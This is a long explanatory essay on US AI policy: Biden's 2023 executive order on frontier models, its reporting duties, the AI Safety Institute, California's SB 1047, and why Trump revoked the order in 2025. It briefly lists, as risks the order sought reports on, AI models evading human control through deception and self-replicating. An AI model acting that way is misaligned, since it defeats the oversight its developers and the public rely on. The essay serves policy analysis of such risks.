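# What AI safety advocates learned from the 2025 reversal of US AI policy

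## The 2023 executive order and why advocates relied on it

Executive Order 14110 was the main federal measure on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, to 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In the order, a written instruction to federal agencies, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that train the most powerful AI models, and told several agencies to work on ways to test such models. AI safety advocates, the people and organisations that press for public rules against severe harm from the most capable AI systems, saw the order as the closest thing the country had to a federal rule on frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

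One line of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the 2023 order. It is item (ggg) of a lettered list, between an order on ending COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. To justify the whole list, Trump cited diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but not AI. The White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* gives the list's total as 78 orders and memoranda.

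People disagree about whether the order's contents provoked its repeal. Either way, advocates now had to ask what sort of rule could outlast the president who favoured it.

### Five kinds of rule and how each one ends

The answer depends on who must agree before a rule disappears.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, alone | Any later president, alone; a court; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated |
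| Agency regulation | A federal agency using a power that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments | The agency, usually by the same steps; a court; Congress |
| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president, or two thirds of each chamber over a veto | Congress, by a new law; a court |
| State law | A state's legislature and governor | The same state, by a new law; a court; a federal law that displaces it |
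| Voluntary commitment | A company | The company, whenever it likes |

The Congressional Research Service advises members of Congress in *Executive Orders* that a president may amend, rescind or revoke an order from any earlier administration. On some subjects, presidents have reversed one another for decades. Bill Clinton revoked his predecessor's order on notices to workers about union dues in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. Many orders still survive a change of party, because they stay in force unless a new president cares enough to revoke them. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the same service, quotes an adviser to Bush who in 2008 described an order on budget earmarks as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with".

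A regulation takes longer to make than an executive order and formally takes longer to repeal, but an administration can stop enforcing it before repealing it. The Commerce Department did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The department issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and companies were to start complying on 15 May. On 13 May, as the law firm Thompson Hine recounts in *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It had not yet published the formal notice, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of export controls, reported that its head had already told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

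Statutes last because repealing one takes the same coalition as passing one. One example is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress enacted as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The act remains in the U.S. Code, where *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* carries the 2023 order only as a note under the act, marked as revoked. But Congress can still withhold a programme's funding, and some laws lapse unless Congress renews them.

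A president cannot override a state law by signing an order. He needs a new federal statute that displaces it, which lawyers call preemption, or a court ruling that an existing statute already does. Such a ruling can require a strained reading of the statute. In December 2025, Trump directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the commission's founding statute preempts state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. Commentators call the theory behind this untested, according to a March 2026 note on the legal site JD Supra.

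Voluntary commitments require companies to share only what they want, when they want, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, observed in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). His essay gives a clear account of what the 2023 order was meant to achieve.

### What Biden ordered

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Much of it concerns discrimination, jobs, privacy, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. Safety advocates cared mostly about section 4, especially the reporting duties in section 4.2.

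Those duties fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works across many contexts and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

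- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

A definition based on capability is hard to apply before training, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do. The order therefore also set compute thresholds, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce chose other criteria. Most models were covered if their training used more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar piece of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because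 a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. This duty covered clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed; at 40 per cent, the run would take about a month. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who owned the hardware to train a reportable model, even before anyone had planned one.

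Developers had to report any current or planned training and the physical and digital security around it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government wrote its own guidance on red-teaming, companies were to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, exploit software, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

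Section 4.2 only required companies to report information to the government. It gave no official the power to stop a training run, set a safety standard or hold back a release.

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, 270 days to write the red-teaming guidance. By the same deadline, NIST was to extend two existing guides, on AI risk and on secure software, to generative AI, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats. The NIST work was meant to encourage industry to agree on standards, and it carried no penalties. It would have put pressure on companies through the reports,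 in which they would eventually have had to disclose how their models did on tests based on NIST's guidance.

### A Korean War law as legal basis

A president cannot impose a duty on private companies without legal authority, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure industrial supplies for the military. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary to administer the act. Earlier presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

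The choice shaped the arguments officials had to make. When the bureau later explained its reasons in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it began with military equipment, signals intelligence and cyber defence. It argued that makers of these products would come to depend on frontier models, so the government needed to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether hostile actors could disable or steal them. It discussed dangerous capabilities last, as something the defence industry had to prepare for. The bureau was asking for the information that safety advocates wanted, but it justified the request by the information's relevance to defence supply.

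Critics thought this was a misuse of the act. Several prominent Republican officials called the reporting duty unlawful, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the government should not use an emergency statute for peacetime purposes with no direct link to defence production. The complaint had some merit. According to Bullock, the government had used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994, and never for open-ended collection of this kind. President George H. W. Bush had warned in 1992 that peacetime use of the section would intrude on business owners and workers.

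Bullock nonetheless judged the legal objection weak. Congress had widened the act's definition of "national defense" over the years to include critical infrastructure, homeland security, energy and space. The text does not limit surveys to a single occasion, and presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes far removed from defense, such as getting natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. He also noted that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the few companies with something to report, and none seemed inclined to sue.

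He was probably right on the law, though no court ever had to decide. But the legal argument was about whether a president may demand such reports. Section 705 leaves the decision to the president's discretion, so a successor who does not want the reports can stop asking for them, however sound the order's legal basis.

Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. For these rules he relied on a different legal authority, combining emergency economic powers with a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. When the White House notified Congress of the revocation in March 2025, Trump added that the 2015 emergency remained in effect.

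### The reporting rule that never became final

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The survey was a one-time request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". The bureau wanted a regulation to meet that requirement, and it published a draft on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order.

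Under the draft rule, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop. The bureau raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and it left the biological models for a separate survey.

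The reporting burden was small. The bureau counted between zero and 15 companies above the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Bullock called the rule a dry, procedural measure that required little more of companies than an occasional email, but he thought it might be the most significant AI regulation yet proposed in the United States. It would have been enforceable, with civil and criminal penalties, and would have let the bureau ask about matters beyond the listed topics, so the questions could change as the models did. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting as such, though Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted the questions standardised and limited to national security.

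The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, just over three months before the change of government. Bullock wrote that month that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the rule. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final version of the rule, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, noted in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*.

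A final reporting rule would have helped somewhat if the bureau had issued one in time, since the new administration would have had to withdraw it formally instead of letting a draft lapse. But the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that the gain might have been only a matter of months, because officials dropped that rule after it was issued and before its main duties began. They might have been less inclined to drop a reporting rule that was already in operation and accepted by the companies, but it would still have depended on the same agency's willingness to send out the questions.

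### The AI Safety Institute

The body that advocates came to value most was the US AI Safety Institute, which the order did not itself create. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, in a speech while visiting Britain for the British government's AI Safety Summit (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit*). The Department of Commerce (2023) said it would establish the institute within NIST to support the tasks that the order had given the department. The institute would help develop standards for testing AI models, evaluate the most advanced ones, and work with similar bodies abroad, starting with the British one.

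No statute created the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* described it as established "at the direction of President Biden". Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce reported that the institute was staffed and running, alongside an AI safety consortium of about 280 members. The institute had only about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco when Trump took office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

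Revoking the order did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. But no law required a Commerce Secretary to keep the institute, fund it or leave its mission alone, so it depended on the department's goodwill. It also had no power to make companies submit models for testing, and relied on them to cooperate voluntarily.

### Why the executive route looked right in 2023

The most obvious reason advocates relied on the order was that Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2023 or 2024. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate throughout those two years, so a statute needed votes from both parties. The House also had no Speaker for three weeks in October 2023 and could pass nothing until it elected Mike Johnson, five days before Biden signed the order. In 2024, the law firm Hinckley Allen told its clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to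 Regulate AI* that the executive branch was acting in the absence of federal legislation.

Biden and Raimondo had already announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. In the executive order, the government sought information about two of the advocates' own worries, self-replication and the evasion of human control, which had concerned a fairly small research community only a few years earlier.

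Advocates also relied on the order because they believed time was short. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Biden did not write of extinction, but he expressed similar urgency when he wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". To anyone who expected dangerous capabilities within a few years, a 90-day deadline was much more useful than a bill in committee. By the end of January 2024, the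 order had placed companies under a legal duty to answer the government's questions.

Bullock also argued that reporting should come first, because almost any stricter system of regulation would need officials who knew what information to ask for and how to interpret it. Collecting reports could begin at once and would build that knowledge inside the government. He still thought that, in an ideal world, Congress would explicitly authorise the order's reporting system, and wrote that "maybe someday it will".

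In 2023, the choice was probably between an executive order and no federal rule at all. Many advocates accepted the order and kept asking Congress for a statute. The weakness of this plan was that officials had to finish the regulation, and Congress had to write the institute into law, before the White House changed hands, and neither happened.

### The advocates

AI safety advocates had never agreed on what they wanted from the government. Legal and policy researchers, such as those at the Institute for Law & AI, analysed statutes and draft rules and tended to favour measures that gave officials more information. Washington groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress and the agencies. Others wanted AI development to stop, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute had called for a pause, and PauseAI, which began in 2023, held street protests demanding one.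 Quarterly reporting to the Commerce Department was a very small step towards what these groups wanted.

Other advocates were already working outside Washington. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode Justice, a youth-led organisation, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, the same month the Bureau of Industry and Security published its reporting rule. The bill divided both the industry and people who worked on AI risk, partly over how it would affect developers who publish their models' weights. Civil-rights and labour groups were a separate constituency, and much of the rest of the 2023 order addressed their concerns. Some of them saw talk of catastrophic risk as a distraction from harms AI was already doing.

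## Did the 2023 order provoke its own repeal?

If the order's contents turned Republicans against AI rules, the advocates who pressed for it did some harm to their own cause and should ask for different things next time. If Trump would have revoked it whatever it contained, they only need to choose something more durable than an executive order.

### From the signing to the party platform

Most large companies welcomed the order. The day after Biden signed it, the White House (2023) published a page of praise from companies including Microsoft, Alphabet and Adobe, and from unions and civil-rights groups. All six members of Congress on the page were Democrats.

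The trade associations were less friendly. NetChoice, a technology lobby group, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. NetChoice's members include Meta, Google and Amazon, which also belonged to groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023). The US Chamber of Commerce praised the order's priorities but told FedScoop that "substantive and process problems still exist".

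Some of this opposition predated the order. In August 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to calls for the White House to make its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" mandatory (*U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness*). That September, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against a "new regulatory superstructure" for AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*).

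On 2 December 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to cancel it. He gave free speech, not safety testing, as his reason, claiming that the Homeland Security Secretary had used AI to censor political speech. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reported that he said he would cancel the order and ban such censorship "on day one".

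Republicans in Congress objected mainly to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the reporting requirement "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, answered that the department was only gathering information. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, told reporters "we'd like to do this with legislation", though he did not doubt Biden's intentions.

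The criticism became organised in early 2024. In January, Politico reported that the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were working together against the reporting duty, according to an excerpt in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). In February, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary. They argued that the act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a technology, according to the Utah Attorney General, who led the effort. ALEC, a conservative association of state legislators, warned that breaches of the act are federal felonies punishable by fines of up to $10,000 and imprisonment, whereas the companies' earlier commitments had been voluntary.

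Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on technology, became much more hostile to the order during these months. In December 2023 she said that it mostly dealt with risky uses of AI "as opposed to regulating the technology itself", and she supported its measures on hiring experts (House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023)). At her March 2024 hearing she still praised the hiring provisions but called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" (House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024)). She argued that an emergency power over a permanent technology would never expire, that companies might take their work abroad, and that hackers could steal the reports and use them as a list of targets.

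One of her witnesses, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of new technology, was more precise about the problem. In his written statement, *Chilson Testimony* (2024), he accepted that Biden had authority for many of the order's provisions and said that an order limited to the government's own use of AI "would have been on solid legal ground".

Cruz made a different complaint at a Senate Commerce Committee meeting in July 2024. He said that rich AI entrepreneurs were exaggerating "theoretical" dangers, placing former employees in government and then applauding rules that would shield the entrepreneurs from competition (Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). He also proposed an amendment to rescind the order, which the committee blocked 14 to 12 along party lines (Communications Daily's *Senate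 Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*, 2024).

By then repeal was Republican policy. The Republican National Committee's executive committee adopted the 2024 platform on 8 July, and convention delegates approved it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform promised to repeal the 2023 order, calling it "dangerous" and saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

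The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump that month. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen complained on their podcast of "onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. Horowitz read out the platform's promise, approved of it, and said the two had discussed the proposals with Trump at dinner. In December 2024, after the election, Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that meetings with Biden officials that spring had helped persuade him to back Trump. By his recollection, the officials said they expected a few large companies to control AI under close government supervision.

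### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature debated a stricter measure during the same months. SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations in training, the same compute threshold as in the 2023 order, and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy;
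- keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue companies that broke these rules, and it would have protected employees who reported dangers. Unlike Biden's reporting duty, it would have made companies responsible for preventing harm.

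OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI said the federal government should set rules on the security risks of frontier models. Many academics and start-up founders feared that developers who publish their models' weights would be liable for how others used them. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in the House also opposed the bill. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had urged Congress to fund the agencies' work under Biden's order. Wiener weakened the bill in August, dropping a proposed new state regulator, and Anthropic then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it six weeks after endorsing Trump.

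The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a test based on size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a developer was deploying a system in a high-risk setting. He signed several narrower AI bills that month.

### Four explanations for the repeal

People who followed these events explain the repeal in four ways. Each would lead us to expect a different record.

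| Explanation | What we should then observe |
|---|---|
| The order's contents caused a backlash | Opposition grows after October 2023, critics object to particular provisions, and Trump spares AI measures that lack those provisions |
| Any Biden order would have fallen | Trump revokes nearly all of Biden's orders, including the others on AI, and Republicans accept similar measures from a Republican president |
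| An industry campaign did it | Companies under the reporting duty fight it, Trump's promise follows their lobbying, and he spares only what the industry likes |
| A general turn against regulation did it | The same arguments defeat AI rules that have nothing to do with Biden, and Republicans keep opposing such rules afterwards |

#### Would any Biden order have fallen?

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 documents on 20 January 2025, of which 67 were executive orders and 11 were memoranda. Biden had signed 162 executive orders, so about three fifths survived that day. Orders from the same period as the AI order survived at a higher rate. Going by serial numbers, Biden signed 43 between February 2023 and the end of 2024, and Trump revoked seven of them.

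The comparison weakens this explanation less than it seems to, because many of the surviving orders dealt with matters such as sanctions and federal pay, which few Republicans had any reason to undo. Besides AI, the seven revoked orders covered racial equity, the review of new regulations, environmental justice, COVID-19 vaccination, sanctions over the West Bank and Hispanic-serving colleges. The parties had already taken sides on most of these subjects. Trump also revoked several routine orders from January 2025 on who would run various departments in an emergency, so an order did not have to be controversial to be revoked.

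Presidents do not automatically repeal a rival's AI policy. Biden kept the AI orders from Trump's first term, as Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) noted. In January 2025, Trump left several of Biden's AI policies in place. Among them, *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*, by the law firm Quarles & Brady, lists an order opening federal land to AI data centres, a cybersecurity order with AI provisions, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department dropped four months later.

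The data-centre order is the most useful comparison. Biden signed it six days before leaving office, and it required developers to obtain clean energy and meet high labour standards, conditions that Republicans might have been expected to dislike. When reporters asked Trump about it, he seemed not to know the order, but said it "sounds to me like it's something that I would like", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. Biden's signature alone was therefore not enough to get an AI order revoked on Trump's first day. Trump revoked this one six months later, on 23 July 2025, in Executive Order 14318, his own order on data-centre permits. The data-centre order differed from the 2023 order in at least two ways: it placed no reporting duty on developers of frontier models, and Trump had not spent a year promising to cancel it. One comparison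 is not enough to tell which difference explains why he left it in place in January.

#### Did the industry bring it down?

The companies that had to file reports did not lead the opposition to the order. Microsoft and Alphabet had praised it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Even after the repeal, Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale, told reporters there were parts of the order "that we strongly agree with". Cruz himself described the order as something the big AI companies wanted.

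Investors and trade associations campaigned for repeal, but the timing makes it hard to attribute Trump's original promise to them. He made it in December 2023, and the main evidence of his contact with investors comes from mid-2024. The Tech Oversight Project's *Project 2025 and RNC platform* (2024) records that he raised money from technology executives in San Francisco then, and he also discussed the proposals with Andreessen and Horowitz. The campaign may have helped keep the promise in the platform and on the list for his first day. The data-centre order is weak evidence either way. NetChoice's *Good Intentions, Bad Execution* attacked its "politically-motivated mandates", and Trump left it in place in January 2025 but revoked it that July.

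In 2026, a few well-placed people could still sway Trump. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that on 21 May he postponed signing his own order on testing advanced models after lobbying by David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that technology companies had been "broadly supportive" of testing. Personal access mattered more that day than the industry's general opinion. The same may have been true in 2024, though there is much less evidence for that year.

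#### Was it part of a wider turn against regulation?

SB 1047 is good evidence for this explanation. The bill had no connection to the Defense Production Act or to Biden, yet its opponents made many of the same arguments about innovation and start-ups, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had warned at a Senate hearing in July 2024 that "preemptive overregulation" would entrench the largest technology companies. Hostility to AI regulation in 2024 would have hurt the order even without a partisan quarrel. However, California's legislature passed the bill, and some of its opponents wanted federal rules instead.

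Republicans' later behaviour fits this explanation poorly. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision restricting state AI laws. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Before that, his administration had already been running what Fortune called a kind of "ad hoc licensing process" for Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration's two measures differ from Biden's reporting duty, and voluntary testing avoids the legal objection, but a party opposed to all federal scrutiny of frontier models would not have adopted them.

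The state attorneys general are harder to interpret. NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* describes a November 2025 letter urging Congress not to block state AI laws. Seven of the 20 states that attacked Biden's order in 2024 joined the letter. They had not necessarily changed their minds about AI, because in both letters they were resisting federal control, first by Biden's Commerce Department and then by Congress.

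Cruz is the clearest case of a Republican who objected to regulation itself. He opposed new AI rules before the order existed, and in December 2025 he was still "a leading advocate for a moratorium on state AI laws" (Roll Call, *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws*, 2025).

#### Did the contents cause the backlash?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Biden's unilateral action "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan support for legislation (R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*). Mace's change of tone and Rounds's preference for a statute lend his claim some support. But Thierer is not neutral, since he wanted Congress to override state AI laws and keep federal rules light. Congress also had not been close to passing a law on frontier models before October 2023. Still, Biden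 gave Republicans who had no settled view of AI constitutional grounds for opposing his approach.

Critics of the order objected to different parts of it. Republicans in Congress attacked the legal basis for the reporting duty, which was the part safety advocates valued most. Trump talked about censorship, while the Republican platform mentioned left-wing ideas and the revocation mentioned diversity programmes. In 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The US presidential election is tractable, very important* wrote that, since Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", it would be a shame if the order's more partisan elements led him to repeal it. The commenter also suspected that Biden would not have signed an order without those elements.

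A few conservatives criticized the safety advocates themselves. The Federalist's *Biden's AI executive order embraces radical ideology over innovation* (2024) attacked the order for its links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, and warned of "highly organized, well-funded extremists". Such criticism was much less prominent in the hearings and the platform than the arguments about presidential power, China and bias.

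#### How far the evidence separates them

The record rules out automatic repeal of everything Biden signed as the explanation, and it makes a campaign by the regulated companies unlikely as the main cause. The other influences are much harder to separate, because partisan hostility, the legal objection and the mood against regulation all grew between December 2023 and July 2024 and reinforced one another.

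The order's contents probably explain the breadth of Republican opposition better than they explain Trump's decision. He promised to repeal the order before most of the legal campaign against it began, and his reason had little to do with testing frontier models. A narrower order that left out the Defense Production Act and the provisions on discrimination might have escaped the first round of revocations, as the data-centre order did, but it would also have lacked the only binding duty that safety advocates had won.

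### The advocates' own argument about Republicans

Advocates debated the same point in 2025 in the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. One commenter argued that advocates had taken technical proposals to whoever was in power, which happened to be Biden. When his administration adopted some of them, the commenter said, that was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Another replied that Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and noted that some of them were interested in protecting AI whistleblowers.

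Green-Lowe leaned towards the second view. He attributed the opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden publicly. He wrote that the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the administration's position. Trump's 2026 order suggests Green-Lowe was largely right about the White House, but Cruz's record shows that some of the opposition was firm and unrelated to Biden.

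He nonetheless thought advocates had been careless. His rule was to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. He argued that before backing any policy, advocates should find at least some Republicans willing to support it on the record. If legislators refuse, he said, advocates should not go around them to the White House, because that predictably backfires. A commenter replied with the usual argument for executive action, that Congress had seemed unlikely to act in time.

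The rule is sensible, but it offers less protection than Green-Lowe implied. In July 2024, Cruz tried to attach his repeal amendment to a bill sponsored by a Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, and a Republican, Todd Young of Indiana. He attacked their bill despite its bipartisan sponsorship, calling it a way to expand Biden's order. Cruz's own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar against sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, had 16 co-sponsors from both parties, and Trump signed it in May 2025. But it dealt with a harm that people had already suffered and that few politicians would defend, an advantage that bills on frontier models did not have in 2024.

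## What was undone and what survived, January to June 2025

Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions to agencies but not the work already done under them. By January 2025, officials had published guides, drafted rules, hired specialists and set up new bodies under the 2023 order, and the new administration had to decide what to do with each. *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, by MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted more than 50 federal bodies with tasks under the order and described much of their work as "largely completed". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that the repeal itself had therefore had little practical effect.

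That was true of studies and reports, which an agency finishes once, but not of the reporting duty for frontier developers, which Biden had meant to last indefinitely.

### What Trump told agencies to review

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January, three days after the revocation. He told his advisers on science, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security to review every policy, directive, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order, and to identify any that might obstruct the new national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

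Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever the advisers identified, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. It gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which Trump released in July 2025. The plan's three parts were faster innovation, AI infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The 180-day deadline applied only to the plan, although the Council on Foreign Relations described the whole exercise as a 180-day review. The review was to start immediately and had no end date.

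Trump named only the two memoranda as targets and did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the reporting duty or the testing of frontier models. Civil servants had to guess whether those were targets too. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, they usually respond by taking on no new work, winding down anything reviewers object to, and resuming normal operations only when the new administration endorses a programme. A programme could therefore stall for months without anyone deciding to end it.

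### Documents, rules and programmes

Americans for Responsible Innovation sorted the results of the 2023 order into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. It expected the standalone projects to survive and thought the rest were at risk.

The standalone projects were mostly finished documents and tools, such as the Energy Department's tools for processing permits. The new administration had little reason to withdraw them, because they needed no further money or staff to stay available and did not require anyone to do anything.

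Guidelines were more vulnerable to reversal because agencies were still following them. The most important was the budget office's memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, which restricted uses that affected people's rights or safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the memorandum was at risk because the new administration disliked framing AI in terms of rights and safety. In April 2025, the budget office replaced this memorandum and a second one, but it still required each agency to have a chief AI officer and safeguards for "high-impact" uses. This may be partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required guidance on agencies' use of AI, so the office could rewrite the guidance but not drop it.

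Regulations fared worst. On his first day, Trump froze rulemaking across the government until his appointees could review it. The freeze covered both rules the Commerce Department had drafted under the 2023 order, the one on frontier developers and a January 2024 proposal on foreign customers of American cloud providers. Neither was final by June 2025.

MacKenzie wrote that the repeal ended a requirement for frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. More precisely, it ended Biden's instruction to collect the results but left in place the Commerce Department's power to do so. The bureau in charge explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the department held this power under an older order, Executive Order 13603. The White House list of revocations does not include that order.

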